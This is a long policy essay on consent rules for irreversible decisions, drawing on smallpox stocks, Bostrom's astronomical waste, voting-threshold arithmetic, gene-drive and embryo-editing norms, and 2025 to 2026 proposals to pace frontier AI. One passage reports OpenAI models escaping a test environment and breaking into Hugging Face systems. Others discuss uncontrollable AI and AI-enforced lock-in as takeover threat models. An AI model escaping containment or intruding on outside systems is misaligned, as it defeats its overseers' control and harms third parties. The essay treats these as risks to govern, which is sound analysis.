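Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century (Asher, 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*). Vaccination had wiped out the disease by 1980, but two government laboratories still hold live virus: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and VECTOR, a research centre in Koltsovo, Russia. Scientists would permanently lose the original samples if officials destroyed these stocks, but as long as the stocks exist, an accident or theft could release the virus among people who are no longer vaccinated.

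The World Health Organization (WHO) first planned to dispose of the smallpox virus stocks in 1993. The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox* attributes the delay to pressure from the United States and other developed countries, which said they needed the virus for research in case the disease returned. In September 1994, a WHO committee of ten experts unanimously favoured destroying the stocks. Kreeger's *Smallpox Extermination Proposal Stirs Scientists* reports that the committee thought the dangers of biological warfare and accidental outbreaks outweighed the benefits of research, especially since scientists had alternatives to the live virus.

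The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, decided in 1996 that the stocks should be destroyed. In 1999 it allowed the laboratories to keep them until 2002 at the latest (WHO, *Smallpox eradication*, 2001). WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2003) describes a further temporary extension. In 2011 the Assembly reaffirmed its decision to destroy the virus, but said that members still had to reach consensus on a date, once crucial research was complete (WHO, *Smallpox eradication*, 2019).

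Supporters of destroying the smallpox stocks argue that researchers have the virus's full genome sequence and that manufacturers can make vaccines without the virus itself. Asher reports that a review commissioned by WHO in 2010 found no essential public health purpose for the stocks. Donald Henderson, who led the eradication campaign, told The Independent, "Let's destroy the virus and be done with it." The People's Health Movement, a network of health activists, also wants the stocks destroyed. In *Smallpox eradication*, it points out that the repositories carry some risk and doubts that countries would share vaccines fairly in an outbreak.

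Supporters of keeping the virus want better treatments, and they point out that unknown samples may exist elsewhere. In 2014, workers at an American facility found sixteen old vials, and tests showed that six contained live smallpox virus. Officials destroyed them after sequencing the virus. The find shows that destroying the official stocks might not eliminate the virus, but it doesn't show that scientists need those stocks to respond to an outbreak.

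WHO's advisers have disagreed about which research still needs the stocks of live smallpox virus. WHO reports that in 2018 most members of its advisory committee thought safer vaccines could be developed without live virus, apart from the studies already approved. They were divided on whether diagnostic tests required it, and most thought antiviral drugs still did. American regulators had approved the first antiviral for smallpox, tecovirimat, that July, and the committee wanted a second that worked differently.

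Synthetic biology weakens both sides' arguments. Scientists have already built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from scratch and published their method in 2018. If a laboratory could do the same with smallpox, destroying the stocks would be easier to reverse but would remove less of the danger. WHO rules prohibit attempts to make live smallpox virus from DNA and allow only the two repositories to hold more than 20 percent of its genome.

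The stocks still existed in 2026. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the Assembly endorsed keeping them in 2024 and will review the matter in 2029, or sooner if necessary. WHO's progress report to the 2025 Assembly is worded more cautiously, recording that member states noted the benefits of the research and wanted work on countermeasures to continue. The virus is now also kept to help prevent and treat mpox, a related disease. That need is real, since mpox outbreaks led WHO to declare international emergencies in 2022 and 2024. But a temporary exception can last indefinitely if its supporters keep finding good new uses for it.

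On 22 January 2026, the American government announced in CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) that it had left WHO. One of the two countries holding the virus is now outside the body whose members are due to decide the virus's future. Inspections have continued so far. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* list a visit to the Russian repository in November 2025, and WHO inspected the Atlanta repository from 27 April to 1 May 2026 (WHO, 2026).

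The Assembly has asked for consensus on a date for destruction, which makes destruction hard to approve while retention continues without the same agreement. Each extension may look reasonable on its own, but the risk accumulates. If a five-year extension carried a 1 in 2,000 chance of a release, 200 extensions in a row would carry a 9.5 percent chance (1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰). A more even rule would also require broad agreement for each extension, but it would need a default in case neither option won enough votes. The Assembly could set that default in advance, such as destruction once a named set of studies is complete.

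### The cost of a century's delay

Some philosophers think the greatest loss from delay is the lives that people could have had in space. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxy clusters that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars, and he assumes that the surroundings of an average star could support 10¹⁰ people. On these figures, each second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

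Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should put safety first, even though these numbers seem to support moving as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades loses a tiny share of what people could achieve, while extinction loses all of it. He calculates that lowering existential risk, the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. At that rate, waiting a century is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point.

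Some of the loss from waiting is strictly irreversible, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. But even if people lost one in a billion reachable galaxies every year, they would lose only one ten-millionth of them by waiting a century.

Bostrom's conclusion depends on several ethical assumptions. The absence of a worthwhile life must count as a loss, even though nobody exists to miss it. Well-being must add up across people, with no one counting for less because there are many others, and lives in the distant future must count as much as present ones, or nearly as much. Those future lives must also be worth living.

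The table shows how other assumptions change the result. In this invented example, a step that would open up the long future has a 20 percent risk of permanent catastrophe if people take it today. Each row isolates one downside of waiting a century.

| Cost of waiting | Smallest reduction in risk that justifies a century's wait |
|---|---|
| Lost cosmic resources, at Bostrom's rate | Less than 0.00001 percentage points |
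| A 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction each year from other causes | 0.8 percentage points |
| A yearly discount factor of 0.999 | 8.4 percentage points |
| A yearly discount factor of 0.99 | Impossible, even if waiting removed the whole risk |

The danger from other causes during a delay matters far more than the lost galaxies. Waiting a century does little harm only if people are fairly safe in the meantime, and whether they are is a question of fact that no ethical theory can settle. Even a small discount rate matters much more than the lost galaxies, because it shrinks the value of everything that comes after the delay.

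Bostrom also considers a person-affecting view, on which people have no duty to create extra lives. If nobody alive today could benefit from settling space, extinction would still cut short billions of lives, but preventing it would compete with other urgent goals such as reducing poverty and disease. If medical advances might let some people alive today live long enough to benefit, those people would have reason to want speed as well as safety. Suppose 1 percent of them die each year before the benefits arrive. For them, waiting has the same effect as a yearly discount factor of 0.99, so no reduction in risk could justify a century's delay.

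Bostrom's figures make a much stronger case for a slow procedure than for a permanent veto. Suppose a high threshold adds one percentage point to the chance that people never take a step on which the whole long-term future depends. By his estimate, that is as bad as a delay of more than 10 million years. Someone who shares his assumptions should therefore accept several rounds of review but insist that voters can reconsider every refusal.

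### Repairs and their abuses

One fix is to apply the upper tier to whichever option closes off more choices, even if that option is to do nothing. If the birds will probably die out in the forest, leaving them there should need seven votes, and catching them should be the default. An assessor could compare the options the way the country does in the climate example, by multiplying each possible permanent loss by its probability.

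This makes the assessor's label more valuable to both sides. Opponents of an industry could argue that its ordinary operation does irreversible damage, and if the assessor agreed, four voters out of ten could shut it down. When the estimates are close, a small change in one probability would also shift the burden to the other side. The assessor should reverse the default only when the difference is large enough to survive reasonable disagreement about the numbers.

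Voters could also set a date after which the threshold falls. Good reasons to lower it are that no more useful information is coming or that the opportunity is about to disappear. A long delay is not in itself a reason, since nobody can recover the years already lost. Weitzman's formula gives a rough idea of how far the threshold should fall. For a harm lasting a century, it gave 91 percent, assuming a refused proposal returns in a decade. If there is an even chance that the proposal never returns, the expected loss from refusal rises from 10 units to 55 and the threshold falls to 65 percent. If this is the last opportunity, the threshold is 50 percent.

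Supporters who expect the threshold to fall may stop negotiating and wait. They may also invent a deadline, like a seller who claims to have another buyer. Opponents can abuse the rule by asking for one more study whenever the date approaches. If the Assembly had lowered the threshold for destroying smallpox once researchers finished a list of projects, supporters of keeping the virus would have had a reason to lengthen the list. A safer rule fixes the date when the proposal first comes up and requires a wide majority to postpone it.

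An emergency route would let a small committee act first and ask for broader consent afterwards. If a fire were approaching the forest, the committee could order the biologists to catch the birds, and they would release them unless seven voters ratified the decision within thirty days. This works because the biologists can still open the cages. If a committee released a gene drive, voters who refused to ratify the release a month later could not reverse it. The emergency power should therefore cover only actions that keep the main choice open. Any action that can't wait and can't be undone should require advance consent from a larger group.

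A committee could abuse this power by declaring an emergency whenever it expects to lose the ordinary vote. If it uses the power twenty times, with an independent 5 percent chance each time of making a serious permanent mistake, the chance of at least one is 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰). It could also renew an unpopular measure every thirty days and never hold the vote. To prevent this, the measure should end unless voters ratify it, and the committee should not be able to repeat it without new facts.

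When both options are irreversible, a group could use simple majority. In Moldovanu and Rosar's model, the reason for a higher threshold is that waiting preserves a later choice, and that reason would no longer apply. Other reasons for a high threshold would remain, such as errors that voters share or a much larger loss on one side.

If a simple majority is enough when both options are irreversible, supporters of an irreversible step have an incentive to make the alternative irreversible too. A developer who wants to demolish a historic building could let the roof collapse and then argue that restoration is no longer possible. The assessor should therefore judge the options as they stood before anyone with an interest in the result closed one off.

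Before lowering the threshold, the assessor should also check for a halfway option. The biologists might catch ten birds and leave the other ten in the forest, which would keep both possibilities open for a while. But if ten birds are too few to breed in either place, splitting the flock would be the worst choice.

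## How many actors with sound values each rule needs

The default and the threshold determine who can block an action, but some of those people may want the wrong things even if they have all the facts right. A consent rule then produces good results only if enough of them have sound values, and the number needed depends heavily on the rule.

### How many people must aim at a good future

*Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for the research organisation Forethought, is about how people could reach a future close to the best one available. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) call a future near-best if it has at least 90 percent of the value of the best feasible future, and mostly-great if it has at least 50 percent. They argue that such futures are a narrow target because a single flaw can remove most of the value. For example, a rich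 and free society might own vast numbers of digital beings and treat them far worse than it could.

Moorhouse and MacAskill model this by treating the value of a future as the product of many factors. If a future scores 100 percent on nine factors and 10 percent on the tenth, its average score is 91 percent, but the product is 10 percent.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers whether, under good conditions, most people with power would come to have accurate moral views and act on them. If they would, even a global dictator might well bring about a mostly-great future, and a surprising number of early readers believed this. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people would converge in this way. People agree that health and wealth are good today partly because both help with almost any goal, and that agreement may break down once everyone has plenty. People may also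 find moral facts, if there are any, too strange to act on, and if there are none, there is little reason to expect different people to end up with the same values.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about a minority that can trade with everyone else. They consider minorities as small as one in a million people (about 8,000 people today), weighted by power. If most people care little about digital beings, a minority that cares a lot could pay them to treat those beings better. Such trade fails if power belongs to a group so small that nobody in it has the right views, or if a majority bans something that only the minority values.

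Forethought concludes from the point about majority bans that some ways of making collective decisions could be predictably much better than others. This point needs little speculation, although a forum reply, *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, describes the essays as often too speculative and their central argument as surprisingly robust. A simple count shows how far consent rules differ.

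### The count for ten actors

Call an actor sound if they have accurate moral views and act on them. Suppose sound actors support every good project and oppose every bad one, while all other actors do the opposite. Suppose also that nobody gets the facts wrong or mislabels an action, and that everyone obeys the rule.

If any of *n* actors may do anything alone, one sound actor can start a good project, but all *n* must be sound to avoid a catastrophe. If every action needs unanimous consent, one sound actor can block a catastrophe, but all *n* must be sound for a good project to start. Under a two-tier rule that requires unanimity only for irreversible actions, one sound actor can both start a good reversible project and block an irreversible catastrophe.

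If an action needs *k* of *n* votes, passing a good one takes *k* sound actors and blocking a bad one takes *n* − *k* + 1. These numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so a single threshold can make one task easier only by making the other harder. A two-tier rule avoids this by using one *k* for reversible actions and another for irreversible ones.

In an invented example, each of ten actors independently has a 30 percent chance of being sound, as would happen if six in ten actors had accurate views and half of those acted on them.

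| Votes needed | A good reversible project can start | The group stops an irreversible catastrophe | A good irreversible act passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for everything | 97.2% | 0.0006% | 97.2% |
| Six for everything | 4.7% | 15.0% | 4.7% |
| Eight for everything | 0.16% | 61.7% | 0.16% |
| Ten for everything | 0.0006% | 97.2% | 0.0006% |
| One if reversible, eight if not | 97.2% | 61.7% | 0.16% |
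| One if reversible, ten if not | 97.2% | 97.2% | 0.0006% |

The chance that at least one actor is sound is 97.2 percent (1 − 0.7¹⁰), and the chance that all ten are sound is 0.0006 percent (0.3¹⁰). With a threshold of eight, three sound actors can block an action, and the chance of having at least three is 61.7 percent.

The result depends heavily on how common sound actors are. If each actor has only a 10 percent chance of being sound, the chance of having at least one falls to 65 percent, and the chance of at least three falls to 7 percent. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) suggests that people who become global dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. If this is also true of other powerful people, though to a lesser degree, 30 percent may be too high.

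Giving more people a veto makes it more likely that at least one of them has sound values. If only one person in a million does, a group of ten has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including such a person, and a group would need about three million people for a 95 percent chance. All three million would then have to agree before anyone could take an irreversible action, even a good one.

The assumption that actors without sound values always support catastrophes is too pessimistic for many dangers, because even a selfish actor will veto a plan that would probably kill them. Sound values matter most when the victims, such as animals or digital beings designed never to complain, have no vote. If unsound actors instead vote at random, a threshold of eight stops 99.5 percent of catastrophes and passes 26 percent of good irreversible acts, compared with 61.7 and 0.16 percent in the worst case.

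### Blocking a lasting guarantee of rights

The strictest two-tier rule makes good irreversible acts nearly impossible. Suppose the ten actors consider a permanent guarantee of rights for digital beings. One actor who profits from owning such beings can block it, even if the other nine agree.

Losing such acts also weakens the protection against catastrophe. If ten new actors take over in each generation, and each generation could take a catastrophic step, the chance that each of the first twenty generations includes at least one sound actor is 56 percent (0.972²⁰). A permanent ban in the first generation would remove the danger, but if the ban is irreversible, it needs all ten votes.

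A lower threshold helps only if sound actors are fairly common. If each actor has a 70 percent chance of being sound, a threshold of eight stops 99.8 percent of catastrophes and allows 38 percent of good irreversible acts, while unanimity allows only 2.8 percent. The case for unanimity is therefore strongest when few people in a group have sound values. The writers of a constitution will find it hard to tell how common sound values are in their group, since almost everyone thinks their own values are sound.

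People could instead adopt a guarantee for a fixed period. Forethought favours explicitly temporary commitments where nobody yet knows the right answer, and gives the rights of AI systems as an example. The first agreements on Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, were temporary, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. But people may spend heavily on gaining influence before each renewal, and those the guarantee protects can never fully rely on it.

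A permanent guarantee could also be a mistake. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that digital beings with too few rights might be much worse off than necessary, while a fast-growing digital population with full voting rights could soon control society. On some moral views, that would lose almost everything worthwhile. This is a good reason to keep such guarantees in the upper tier, even though that makes a good guarantee harder to pass.

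### Buying votes and making threats

Sound actors might be able to buy the votes they lack. If three sound actors each value the guarantee at 10 units and it would cost each of the other seven actors 1 unit, the three could compensate the seven in full and still be 23 units better off. Under unanimity, though, each of the seven can hold out for more.

Bargaining also makes threats possible. In Forethought's example, Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob, who cares about them, gives her what she wants. People with sound values may be less willing to make such threats, so they could lose most of their resources to people who do. If people spent 1 percent of all resources on carrying out the worst possible threats, and suffering counted a hundred times as much as happiness, the future would be worse than nothing.

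A two-tier rule could make this problem worse. An actor who wants to take a catastrophic step could use their initiative right to start a cruel but reversible project, then offer to end it if the one sound actor withdraws their veto. The rule could forbid projects meant to extract a vote, but the motive would be hard to prove. Forethought notes that existing laws against blackmail and extortion do not prevent all threats that destroy value.

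### A future full of bad reversible projects

On average, seven of the ten actors in the example are unsound, and the lower tier lets each of them start projects too. Suppose all ten control equal resources, sound actors' projects are as valuable as possible, and the others' projects are worth nothing. The future then has 30 percent of the best feasible value on average, with a 15 percent chance of being mostly-great and about a 1 in 7,000 chance of being near-best. So the rule could stop nearly every irreversible catastrophe and still leave most of the possible value unrealised.

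Reversibility doesn't help if the people who could end a project don't want to. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was killing over 70 billion land animals a year. Governments could close the farms, but the animals can't organise, strike or speak up for themselves, as Forethought observes about chickens.

A right to stop other people's projects, one of the safeguards for the lower tier, may do more harm than good here. If any three actors can stop a project, sound actors can stop bad ones 61.7 percent of the time. But at least three actors are unsound 99.8 percent of the time, and under the worst-case assumption they will stop nearly every good project. The safeguard works well when people broadly agree on what counts as damage.

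A future that falls far short of the best may still be very good. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy and free people, which might have only a small share of the value of the best feasible future. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* includes the reply that the joy and freedom in such a world would still be real. The two-tier rule would still achieve a great deal if most bad reversible projects are merely wasteful, though it would permit a great deal of harm if they cause suffering.

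People may also need less goodwill than the count suggests. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a million people who each own a galaxy. Each person values their own private projects a thousand times as much as a good that everyone values, such as new civilisations of flourishing people. If they all devote their galaxies to the shared good, each gets a million galaxies' worth of it instead of one galaxy's worth of private projects, which makes each person a thousand times better off by their own values.

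An initiative right alone won't bring this about. Suppose ten actors have one unit each to spend, and each actor values their own private project at 5 points and each unit anyone contributes to a shared good at 1 point. Each gets 5 points if everyone spends privately and 10 if everyone contributes. But someone who spends privately while the other nine contribute gets 14, so nobody has a selfish reason to contribute. Forethought therefore recommends spreading power widely while letting a government tax people for shared goods they vote for, and warns against highly fragmented governance. A lower tier that gave every actor complete control of their own resources would be fragmented in this way.

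This solution has limits. If the ten actors valued their private projects at more than 10 points, they would be better off without the agreement. Some people may also spend a fixed share of their money on shared goals, no matter how much good it would do. Shared goals may also be worthless or cruel.

### When ten actors count as one

The count also assumes that the actors' values are independent. If all ten have the same values, there is a 30 percent chance that all are sound and a 70 percent chance that none is. Under every rule in the table, the group then passes good actions 30 percent of the time and stops catastrophes 30 percent of the time. If the ten belong to three traditions and everyone within a tradition agrees, the chance that at least one actor is sound is 66 percent.

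Values can become more alike under pressure. Forethought cites the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy in 1890 after intense pressure from the American government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice, so the pressure seems eventually to have changed beliefs as well as behaviour. In a more extreme case, Forethought imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of his mind, so that ten copies would have ten votes but share one set of values.

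A voting rule cannot create independent values, but its writers can choose whom to include. Adding an actor from an unrepresented tradition raises the chance of a sound veto more than adding one from a tradition that already has several members. The new actor may well have worse values than the existing members. That does little harm to the veto, since one actor with sound values is enough to block a bad act, but it makes a good irreversible act even harder to pass.

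### Recognising the danger and objecting

A sound actor protects the group only if they notice the danger and vote against it. Suppose each sound actor does both half the time, independently of the others. The chance that sound actors block a catastrophe then falls from 97.2 to 80 percent under unanimity, where one vote against is enough, and from 61.7 to 18 percent under a threshold of eight, where three are needed.

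People may stay silent because those who express unusual moral views risk disapproval and may find it harder to trade or cooperate with others. Under unanimity, a lone objector is also an obvious target for anyone who wants the project to go ahead. If eight of ten actors must consent, three objectors can share the pressure, but each may hesitate to speak without knowing that two others will join.

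A secret ballot would make it safer to object and harder to enforce a threat, because nobody could check how anyone had voted. It would also make honest trades harder, because the three actors who wanted to bargain for a guarantee of rights could no longer tell which of the other seven had kept their side of the deal.

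## Irreversible moves after transformative AI and whether the rule could be enforced

A vote protects people from a catastrophe only if it happens before anyone acts and the losing side obeys the result. Transformative AI could make both conditions harder to meet. Some irreversible steps might look like routine engineering until they are complete, and a company or government that expected to lose the vote might go ahead anyway.

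### Moves that nobody might be able to undo

Writers on the long-term future often name five moves of this kind: building AI that humans couldn't stop, seizing power permanently, having AI enforce a set of values or a constitution, sending self-replicating machines to settle space, and creating vast numbers of digital minds. Some of these moves would be much harder to reverse than others.

Building AI that nobody can stop is irreversible by definition, but it is unclear when it becomes irreversible, because a company can usually delete a model that runs only on its own computers. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Hugging Face contained the intrusion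 days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved. A company might not have time to do this with a model that was better at hiding or at copying itself to other computers.

Few companies can train the most capable models today, but rivals follow them closely. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. After about a year, an agreement among the leading companies alone might therefore no longer cover everyone able to train such models.

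A seizure of power could become permanent if machines replaced the soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. People could see a government automating its army, but they couldn't easily tell whether the government meant to defend the country or take it over. They could stop a takeover only while it still depended on enough people who might refuse orders.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) how an institution run by AI could survive what ended earlier regimes. Its founders would record their values in detail, perhaps by storing a digital mind that understood them. Computers would keep several copies of the record and repair any that came to differ from the rest. AI systems would apply the values to new situations, consulting the record in doubtful cases. If these systems also controlled overwhelming force, neither rebels nor foreign powers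 could remove them. Finnveden and his colleagues conclude that such an institution could probably pursue its founders' values for millions of years, and possibly trillions. They claim that this is technically possible but do not predict that anyone will do it.

Keeping several copies of the founders' text and repairing them regularly makes the text much less likely to be lost. Suppose each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of becoming corrupt in a given year, and every year a machine restores all the copies to whatever most of them contain. A single copy has a 37 percent chance of surviving a century. With nine copies, the text is lost only if at least five fail in the same year, and the chance of that in any given year is about 1 in 82 million. But copying doesn't correct a flaw that all the copies share, such as a badly worded clause, and it doesn't ensure that the machines interpret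 the text as its founders would have.

The claim about millions of years is also very demanding. For an institution to have an even chance of lasting a million years, its total yearly risk of ending must stay below about 0.7 in a million, and no human institution provides evidence about risks that small. Holden Karnofsky considers such stability possible, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls lock-in one of the weakest points in his argument and his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". A consent rule doesn't depend on the larger claim, though, because an institution that lasted only a thousand years would still outlast everyone who had voted on it.

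Self-replicating probes are spacecraft that build copies of themselves from the material they find. Suppose one leaves at half the speed of light, and ten years later its opponents send an interceptor at 60 percent of the speed of light. The interceptor needs 50 years to catch up, and by then both are 30 light years away. The probe will have reached the nearest stars before the interceptor leaves, and if it has copied itself there, destroying the original will not stop the copies. Nobody can build such probes today. If AI made them cheap, many governments and companies might be able to launch one.

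Digital minds are a less clear case, because an operator can pause a computer, save its contents and restart it later. But if the minds are conscious, deleting them would kill them, and if they have gained votes, they will probably vote to continue. A thousand minds that doubled in number every month would outnumber humanity within two years. Outsiders could measure how much electricity a data centre used, but they couldn't tell whether its computers were running conscious minds.

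The table applies the earlier test of irreversibility to these moves and shows how many actors could make each one. The entries are rough judgements.

| Move | Truly irreversible? | Who could do it | Would others see it coming? | When could they stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that humans can't stop | Yes, but nobody knows which model would be the first | A few companies, and more every year | They might see the training but miss the danger | Before the model leaves its developer's control |
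| Permanent seizure of power | Only if machines replace the people who enforce it | A few governments, perhaps some AI companies | They might see the automation but not the plan | While enforcers can still refuse |
| Values or a constitution enforced by AI | Perhaps, for a very long time | Whoever already has overwhelming power | Yes, if the founders act openly | While rivals can still resist |
| Self-replicating space settlement | Nearly, once the probes have spread | Nobody yet, later perhaps many | They would probably see a launch but not its purpose | Before launch, or soon after with faster craft |
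| Vast numbers of digital minds | Not physically, but perhaps morally and politically | Anyone with large data centres | They would see the computers but not the minds | Before the minds have rights or votes |

The best chance to stop each move in the table comes early, so voters would often have to decide on a step that is still reversible, such as training a model above a certain level of capability or replacing soldiers with machines. The assessor would therefore have to place some reversible steps in the upper tier because of what they make possible, and many of these would have turned out harmless.

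### What happened to earlier consent norms

Governments and scientists have asked for wide consent before several other irreversible acts. In a 2018 decision, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a United Nations treaty, called on governments to consider releasing organisms with gene drives only after a case-by-case risk assessment and with measures in place to limit harm. Where appropriate, the organisers of a release were also to seek or obtain the consent of the indigenous peoples and local communities it might affect.

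The wording is loose enough that an organiser who "seeks" consent and is refused has arguably complied. The United States has also never joined the convention. The norm had no recorded breach by the end of 2025, because nobody was known to have released an engineered gene drive into the wild, but no gene drive was ready for wide release either. Target Malaria, a research group that hopes to use gene drives, had official approval to work in Burkina Faso and released only modified mosquitoes without a gene drive, but the government still halted its work in August 2025. A state can therefore enforce a veto over releases on territory it controls, but mosquitoes released in a neighbouring country could cross the border without its consent.

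The norm on heritable gene editing was worded more strictly. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit in Washington stated that it would be irresponsible to edit embryos for use in a pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus" that the particular use was appropriate. They did not specify whose agreement would count or how to measure it.

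He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, ignored both conditions. In November 2018, he announced that a woman had given birth to twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child from an edited embryo was born later. He had told several foreign scientists about his plans or the pregnancy, and none spoke out publicly. A court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. The punishment may have deterred others, but it could not undo the edits in the three children, who could pass them on to their own children.

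Astronomers have had less success controlling messages to other civilisations. In 1989, the International Academy of Astronautics drew up principles under which nobody should reply to a signal from another civilisation before international consultations. The principles are voluntary and do not cover unprompted messages. In 2015, a group of scientists and entrepreneurs called for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent such a message. Two years later, METI International, an organisation that favours sending messages, and its partners transmitted one from Norway towards a star about 12 light years away, and nobody punished them. The signal will arrive around 2030, and a reply could reach Earth in the early 2040s.

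People who send such messages argue that radio and radar signals have been leaking from Earth for decades, so one more adds little risk. If they are right, the breach did no harm, but the senders still made that judgement for everyone.

These cases suggest that a consent norm works best when a state has authority over the actor and learns of the plan in time. China had the authority but learned too late. Nobody had clear authority over the message, although its senders did not hide their plans. AI developers are subject to national law, but they stand to gain far more from a breach than He Jiankui did. The risk of a breach also grows with the number of actors able to commit one. If each has a 1 percent chance of breaching a norm in any year, three actors have a 26 percent chance of at least one breach in a decade, while twenty have an 87 percent chance.

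### Proposals for AI, 2025 to 2026

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, has almost the same form as the gene-editing norm. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes superintelligence as AI that is vastly more capable than humans. In Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the signatories ask for a ban until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that this was a call for a global ban rather than a temporary pause. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates and political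 figures from the left and the right.

This proposal comes closest to an upper tier because it forbids an action by default and requires agreement from both experts and the public to permit it. But its signatories, like the organisers of the gene-editing summit, did not set a threshold. "Strong public buy-in" could mean 55 percent of Americans in a poll or two thirds of the voters in every country. A developer who wanted to proceed would prefer the weaker reading, and the signatories did not name anyone to decide which reading applies.

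Public opinion would probably fail either test at present. A reader's comment on *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) gives poll results released with the statement, in which 64 percent opposed developing superhuman AI until it was proven safe and 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an October 2026 poll in which 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. These answers show support for caution, but nobody asked the respondents whether they would accept a foreign government's veto over an American project.

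In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies made a more modest request in *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 of them had signed by a later count. They wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing progress, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AI above a given level of capability is developed in a country or worldwide.

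OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, but most of their employees did not sign it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces an early count in which about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's had signed. These shares are approximate because the staff numbers come from LinkedIn. Mowshowitz also notes that xAI, SpaceX's AI company, was conspicuously missing. Under a rule that lets each company act alone, xAI could go ahead even if all the others agreed not to.

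Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. In an invented example, two companies each earn 8 units if both slow down and 5 if both race. If only one races, it earns 10 and the other earns 2. Each company earns more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and earn 5, although both would earn more if they slowed down together.

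Anthropic's safety commitments show this pressure. An earlier version of its safety policy committed it to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company dropped that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A commitment that depends on rivals' positions is weakest in a close race, when caution puts a company at the greatest disadvantage and may also be most needed.

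By September, Anthropic's chief executive was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with principles for a law. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk were unacceptable. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to build the next generation, except for work on safety.

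The regulator's power to block is a veto held by a government agency rather than by a wide group of people. The 60-to-90-day wait adds delay but no wider consent, and its value depends on what evaluators can learn in that time. The wait could prevent a serious mistake if dangerous behaviour usually appears in the first weeks of testing, but testers would learn little if a model behaves well until it has more power.

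Anthropic has adopted a voluntary wait of 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate and compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, who ought to stop instead of slowing down a little. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models would follow once AI began to improve itself, so the waits would total only 84 days. His criticism is strong unless tests can give a warning in time, because a driver who can see the edge only has to go slowly enough to stop.

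Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and that Amodei would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with the progress on security by January. Hours after Amodei's essay, the leaders of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. In a second post, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz points out that a company can set a good example for the others even from second place in the race. The weakness of all these voluntary steps is that the company that takes them can also end them.

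Others want rules that a company cannot withdraw from. A September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) called on the leading laboratories to negotiate a common pace that third parties could verify. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Amodei rejects a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

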